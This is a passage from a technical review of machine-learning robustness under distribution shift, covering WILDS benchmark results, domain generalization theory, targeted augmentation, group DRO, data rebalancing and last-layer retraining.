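Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. This update, WILDS 2.0, gives the most direct test of whether success on a constructed split carries over to naturally occurring shifts. The researchers ran their implementations first on DomainNet, where models train on labelled photographs and are tested on sketches, and then on the WILDS datasets.

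Besides CORAL and FixMatch they tested four other methods:

- DANN trains a network so that a second network cannot tell from its features whether an image came from the labelled or the unlabelled data.
- Pseudo-Label trains a network on its own confident predictions.
- Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network fully, then uses its predictions to train a "student" on distorted images.
- SwAV is a form of pretraining without labels, in which a network learns to assign different altered versions of an image to the same cluster.

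| Method | DomainNet, photo to sketch | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 33.6 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 39.4 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1 | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 50.2 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 39.7 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 38.2 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

Five of the six other methods beat standard training (ERM) on sketches. FixMatch beat it by 14 points there but trailed it by 11 on Camelyon17's tumour slides. Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ERM on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and no method beat it on iWildCam. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between results on sketches and results on either Camelyon17 or FMoW was zero, though seven methods are too few for a precise estimate.

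Part of the contrast may come from tuning. For DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice and chose hyperparameters using labelled sketches. For WILDS, they used labelled data from separate validation domains, such as another hospital. ERM was also tuned on labelled sketches, but FixMatch has more hyperparameters and so more to gain. The starting networks differed too, since the DomainNet models were pretrained on ImageNet and the Camelyon17 models were not. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the FMoW and iWildCam models also started from ImageNet weights and FixMatch still did worse than ERM.

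Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch performs poorly because it relabels images from the start of training, when many of its guesses are wrong. Noisy Student labels images only after its teacher has finished training. Their hypothesis fits the WILDS results but doesn't explain why early guesses did so little harm on sketches.

Some of the successes were large. Ordinary augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, raised ERM's score on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. The alterations included random colour changes, which resemble differences in staining. SwAV pretraining raised the score to 91.4%, close to its ID score of 92.3%. The model had no labels from the test hospital, so this result largely rules out the concern that the hospital's slides are much harder to read. However, SwAV trained on unlabelled slides from that hospital, so the result shows adaptation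 to a known hospital rather than generalization to an unknown one.

On other datasets the gap stayed wide. Noisy Student scored 61.3% ID and 37.8% OOD on FMoW, and 47.5 and 32.1 on iWildCam. When Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM with the true labels for photographs from 3,215 additional cameras, none of them in the test set, its OOD score on iWildCam rose from 32.2 to 44.0. The additional labelled domains helped much more than any method that used the same photographs without labels.

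The methods did not help on text, molecules or wheat detection. The most successful ones depend on altering an image without changing its correct label, and comparable techniques for text and molecules are less developed.

### Why general-purpose methods gain little

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, explain the weak results of domain generalization methods through model complexity. Suppose nature draws domains at random from some larger population, and a researcher has $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each. For losses between 0 and 1, and under a mild smoothness condition, they prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

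$$L_{\text{new}}(f) \le \hat{L}_{\text{train}}(f) + 2\big[\mathcal{R}_{n}(\mathcal{F}) + \mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})\big] + 3\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new domains and $\hat{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss. Each $\mathcal{R}$ term is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily models in the class can fit random noise. Increasing $m$, the number of examples per domain, shrinks $\mathcal{R}_{mn}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$. But $\mathcal{R}_{n}$ and the final square root do not depend on $m$, so more slides from the same three hospitals would not reduce them. To do well on new domains, a model should therefore be simpler than the best model for the old domains.

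CORAL, IRM and other methods built for new domains may work mainly by making a network simpler or more complex, which a researcher can also do by tuning standard training (ERM). Li, Gouk and Hospedales trained small networks with ERM and seven other methods and found that accuracy on new domains depended on the network's measured complexity. ERM networks saved at different stages of training covered a similar range of accuracy.

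The formula is too loose to predict actual error rates. With three training domains and $\delta = 0.05$, its last term alone is more than 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The experiments also used small networks or linear classifiers on fixed features, so a method might still do more in a large network. The account explains less about SwAV or targeted augmentation, which bring in new data or knowledge.

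In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results when they selected models on held-back images from the training domains than on left-out domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales found the reverse for linear classifiers, which they could tune precisely, and they recommend selecting on left-out domains. On Terra Incognita, this gave 45.4% accuracy, against 38.8% for selecting on held-back images. On VLCS, a set of four photo collections, the two methods tied. They attribute DomainBed's result to its noisy search, which used 20 settings and three runs. Koh and colleagues also found that validation on separate domains worked as well or better. Their datasets mostly have many more domains than DomainBed's, which makes performance on a left-out domain a better guide to performance on a new one.

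*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many algorithms achieve similar features across the training domains but not on unseen ones. This is a direct problem for methods like CORAL. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested a classic theory that bounds a model's error on a new domain using the distance between the old and new data. They found that the theory does not tightly explain ERM's performance, so ERM's success still lacks a full theoretical explanation.

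### Augmentation for a particular application

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, made larger gains by using knowledge of each application. They distinguished features that vary between domains by chance from features that vary but remain useful. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal doesn't help identify animals at another camera, but the habitat does, because a wild elephant is much more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. A method that removes every difference between cameras therefore loses useful information about the habitat.

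The augmentation for iWildCam cuts out the animal and pastes it onto another background, taken only from cameras that have photographed the same species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. The augmentation for Camelyon17 randomly varies the colours of the two standard stains and leaves the shapes of the cells unchanged.

A linear model illustrates why randomizing features that vary between domains but aren't useful for prediction should help. Suppose 100 features vary between domains, only 10 of them are useful, and there are 50 training domains. Because there are fewer domains than varying features, the useless features happen to correlate with the useful ones, and a model can learn these correlations. More examples from the same 50 domains do not remove them. Randomizing the 90 useless features leaves only 10 that matter, and 50 domains are enough for those.

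Targeted augmentation raised the OOD score from 33.3 to 36.5 on iWildCam and from 75.3% to 90.5% on Camelyon17, compared with generic augmentation and methods that seek similar features across domains. On a new dataset of bird calls from different microphones, the score rose from 31.8 to 37.8. The Camelyon17 gain would be smaller if measured against the 82.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary augmentation in a different set-up. But 90.5% nearly equals SwAV's result, and Gao and colleagues needed no slides from the test hospital. Targeted augmentation requires someone to know which differences are irrelevant and how to randomize them. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025), for example, continues this work.

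### Newer pretraining and the limits of the old tests

WILDS has kept the same labelled data and metrics since 2021, so results from newer models can be compared directly with early ones. The DistShift organizers noted in 2023 that fine-tuned foundation models led on several WILDS datasets but had not closed the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, and that fine-tuning can itself reduce robustness. A developer who fine-tunes such a model therefore cannot judge the result by ID accuracy alone, because OOD accuracy may fall while ID accuracy rises.

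Better pretraining can matter more than the choice among DomainBed's methods. Li, Gouk and Hospedales took fixed features from DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on them. The classifier scored 73.6% on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, and 80.4% on VLCS. The best of the 14 methods in DomainBed's published version, with training-domain validation, scored 68.7% and 78.8%. On PACS the linear classifier did worse, with 74.3% against 86.3%. The two studies used different set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the classifier's advantage on Office-Home is larger than any DomainBed method's lead over standard training (ERM) on that dataset.

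Pretraining also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from weights learned without labels and testing on several unseen domains instead of one. It warns that information about the test domain can leak into the choice of hyperparameters even under DomainBed's rules.

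## Group DRO and shifts between subpopulations

A subpopulation shift involves no new groups, so a training method can act directly on the groups that a model serves badly. Standard training (ERM) is easiest to beat in this setting. Group DRO replaces ERM's average loss with the average loss of the worst-off group:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

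Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Someone must define the groups beforehand and label each training example with its group, but the model does not need the group label at test time.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 1.0 on the remaining 5%, while model B has a loss of 0.3 on both groups. ERM selects A because its average loss is 0.145, compared with 0.3 for B. Group DRO selects B because its worst group loss is 0.3, compared with 1.0 for A.

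Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to train neural networks with this objective. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
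3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

In practice the algorithm uses batches of examples, so one update can change several weights. With equal starting weights, a step size of 1 and model A's two losses, one update gives the large group a weight of about 0.29 and the small group 0.71. A second update with the same losses would raise the small group's weight to 0.86. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM for the same number of passes through the data.

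Weighting the groups equally would be enough to favour B in this example, since A's loss would average 0.55 and B's 0.3. Some of group DRO's benefit may therefore come from ignoring group sizes, which simpler methods can also do.

### Why regularization matters

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which the correct label tends to occur together with an irrelevant attribute.

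- **Waterbirds** contains photographs of birds that the researchers cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- **MultiNLI** contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a second sentence that follows from the first.

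The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 (97.3) | 76.9 (97.4) | 6.7 (93.8) | 86.0 (93.2) |
| CelebA | 41.1 (94.8) | 41.1 (94.7) | 25.0 (94.6) | 88.3 (91.8) |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 (82.5) | 66.4 (82.0) | 66.0 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) |

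Under standard training, both methods fit at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group. If a network's loss is close to zero on every example, its average and worst-group losses are too, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The failures appear only on test data. A network can memorize the few blond men in CelebA without learning to recognize blond hair on other men.

Regularization limits how closely a network fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues regularized networks by either stopping training early or strongly penalizing large parameters. The networks could then no longer fit every training example, and ERM and group DRO distributed the errors differently across groups. With early stopping on CelebA, ERM got only 14.2% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 85.1%. Most of this advantage remained on the test data.

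Comparing 88.3 with 25.0 on CelebA exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made ERM worse. Compared with fully trained ERM, group DRO's accuracy was 47 points higher in the worst group and 3 points lower on average.

Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with a tuned constant $C$, to make training focus more on small groups. With a strong penalty on parameters, the added term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

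### Real comments and the case for simple rebalancing

CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, tests group DRO on unaltered online comments labeled toxic or harmless. A classifier's score is its lowest accuracy across 16 groups, each pairing one of eight demographic identities with one of the two labels. Koh and colleagues found that ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, while average accuracy fell to 89.9%.

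CORAL and IRM also did well, with 65.6% and 66.3%, but their penalties made no measurable difference. Koh and colleagues trained both with a sampling scheme that drew equally from four groups, defined by toxicity and by whether the comment mentioned Black people, and this sampling alone gave 66.2%.

An even simpler method, sampling toxic and harmless comments equally, reached 69.2% without any demographic information. That is 13 of group DRO's 14 points of improvement, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, which had a somewhat different set-up, ERM with balanced classes reached 66.6%. Only about 11% of the comments are toxic, and much of ERM's difficulty came from missing them.

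In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on all four datasets. They balanced the data by reweighting, which draws examples from small classes or groups more often, or by subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the size of the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

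| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighting classes | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO averages 80.5% and group subsampling 78.8%, but the lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, and subsampling averages slightly higher on the other three datasets. ERM also does far better here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where its best CelebA result was 47.8%. The wider search over learning rates and batch sizes is a likely reason, so part of group DRO's original advantage may have come from weak tuning of ERM.

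MultiNLI is good evidence that the objective itself can matter. Sagawa and colleagues had found the same exception, with group DRO scoring 77.7%, ERM 66.4% and reweighting groups 64.8%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too rare to dominate the task. Subsampling removes their link to the label but discards most of the data, so the model lacks examples to learn everything else, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights more gently.

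The success of subsampling also casts doubt on the benchmarks. On Waterbirds, subsampling keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, so the model trains on only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet it still matches group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data, and they ask whether these benchmarks represent a real problem.

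### Why weights can stop mattering

Theory helps to explain why reweighting and group DRO need regularization while subsampling does not. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied every method that minimizes a weighted average loss, including methods that change the weights during training. For a linear model with squared loss, each training step is

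$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} x_i \big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Whatever the weights, every step is a combination of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the inputs are linearly independent and the model has more parameters than examples, exactly one such combination, added to the starting point, fits all the labels. The weights affect the path to this solution but cannot change where it ends.

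Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, on which ERM, reweighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. They then proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably reduce the fit to the training data, as in the CelebA experiments.

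Subsampling avoids the problem because removing some of the inputs $x_i$ changes the solution. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can lower a linear classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

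Reweighting need not fail in every network that fits its data, though. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, a paper presented at the first DistShift workshop, blame the usual loss functions for classification. Let $z$ be the margin, which measures how confidently the model gives the correct answer. For large margins, the usual losses behave like $e^{-z}$. Multiplying such a loss by a weight $w$ has the same effect as reducing the margin by a fixed amount:

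$$w e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

As training continues, the margins grow without limit and the fixed amount $\ln w$ becomes negligible. Wang and colleagues instead use a loss that behaves like $1/z^{\alpha}$ for large margins $z$. With this loss, a weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor, so its effect persists however long training lasts.

They proved that, in a simplified problem with one rare class and one common class, the usual loss leads to a test error of at least 1/8. With their alternative loss and suitable weights, the error approaches zero as the sample grows. In neural network experiments on datasets including CelebA, their loss beat the usual loss by up to 9 points when both used reweighting. Zhai and colleagues' result for squared loss is consistent with this, because squared loss requires each output to equal a fixed number, whereas a classifier can separate the classes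 in many ways.

These theorems describe training that continues indefinitely. Real training stops sooner, which may be why group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds even under standard training.

### Retraining only the last layer

If ERM already learns to recognize the bird as well as the background, there may be no need to retrain the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether it does by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey, which was possible because the dataset is synthetic. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

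Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features a model had learned through empirical risk minimization and retrained only the last layer, using a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. They cite group DRO results of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same datasets, in the same order. Group DRO needs group labels for the entire training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the validation data.

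Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski made a similar argument for unseen domains in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* at DistShift 2022. Their experiment suggests that ERM already learns sufficient features and that the main difficulty is finding a robust predictor on top of them. They expect excellent results from retraining the last layer on a little data from the new domain. This helps a hospital that can label some of its own slides, but not a developer who has no data from that hospital.

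Networks also don't always learn good features. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, they could not recover the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining can help the worst group in medical data but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

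A theoretical analysis in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) separates worst-group error into one part for the classifier's reliance on spurious features and another for its use of relevant features. Reducing the error requires progress on both. For example, a new last layer can ignore the background, but it cannot use information about the bird that the earlier layers discarded.

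### Different kinds of subpopulation shift

Most of these experiments involve a spurious correlation, which is only one kind of subpopulation shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguished four kinds and trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets.

- In a **spurious correlation**, an irrelevant attribute goes with a label in training but not in testing.
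- In **class imbalance**, some labels are rare.
- In **attribute imbalance**, some attributes are rare, whatever the label.
- In **attribute generalization**, some attributes in the test data never occur in training. This makes it close to domain generalization.

Without group labels, existing methods consistently improved on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and did worse than ERM on attribute generalization. ERM is therefore hard to beat when the test groups are new, as it was on the WILDS datasets with unseen domains.

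Yang and colleagues also balanced the last layer and the earlier layers separately. Balancing the last layer improved average worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for class imbalance. It did not help with attribute imbalance, where balancing the earlier layers gave a small gain of 1.1 points. The attribute imbalance result limits the claim that ERM's features are sufficient.

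Without group labels, group DRO has to treat the classes as its groups. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with a strong class imbalance, this still raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. Resampling the classes gave 74.3%, so rebalancing again explains nearly all of the gain. On MultiNLI, where the three classes are equally common, group DRO scored 64.1% and ERM 66.4%. Group DRO's advantage on that dataset depends on knowing which sentences contain negation.

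Group labels also matter for model selection. In the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM. Yang and colleagues found a substitute that needs no group labels, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. Over six datasets, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible stopping point on average, while selecting by overall accuracy fell 15 points short. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy for comparisons without group labels.

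Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive predictions were wrong. A hospital that chose an X-ray model by worst-group accuracy alone could therefore get many false alarms.

### Synthetic benchmarks, poor group labels and noisy groups

Much of the evidence for group DRO comes from Waterbirds, which is as artificial as many of the benchmarks the DistShift organizers wanted to supplement. CelebA and MultiNLI contain unaltered data, but researchers chose the tasks because they knew of a strong spurious correlation. CivilComments and the medical datasets are closer to real applications, and simple rebalancing did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments and CheXpert.

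Researchers still rely on the older tests. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which studies how to find groups without labels, uses five benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA, two based on handwritten digits, and a set of skin images in which the spurious features are artifacts of how people took the pictures. It uses group DRO as the baseline with full group labels.

Real applications often lack good group labels. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high when the groups are imperfect, but the choice of groups can still shift errors from one group to another. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues defined groups by mentions of Black people because accuracy was lowest on harmless comments that mentioned them. Accuracy improved slightly on these comments but fell on others, including harmless comments that mentioned LGBTQ people.

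In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups only from 51.3% to 56.3% on one CelebA smile-detection task. CFKD, a method that uses no group labels, reached 79.6%. Some results for group DRO also fluctuated, most likely because the validation data had only two examples from each minority group, too few to select models reliably.

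A gap between groups may also be unrelated to distribution shift, as in the data on New York police stops that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of the 506,283 stops. Koh and colleagues set their model's threshold to catch 60% of all weapons. Among the people it flagged, 36.2% of white pedestrians had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of Black pedestrians.

The second figure was 13.1% for a model trained on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians. Results were similar for the Bronx, the worst-scoring borough, with 7.4% after training on the Bronx alone and 7.5% after training on all boroughs. Black and Hispanic pedestrians also account for more than 90% of the stops, so they are not a minority in the data. Koh and colleagues suggest that biased policing may have made the records noisier for some groups, and that a better model might need other information.

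They did not try group DRO on these records, because they thought it unlikely to help. If no model can reduce a group's loss, group DRO will keep giving that group a high weight and may sacrifice accuracy on other groups for no benefit. One possible remedy is to estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group and subtract it from the group's actual loss. But this estimate is hard to make for small groups. In CivilComments, for example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, too few to train an accurate model on those comments alone.
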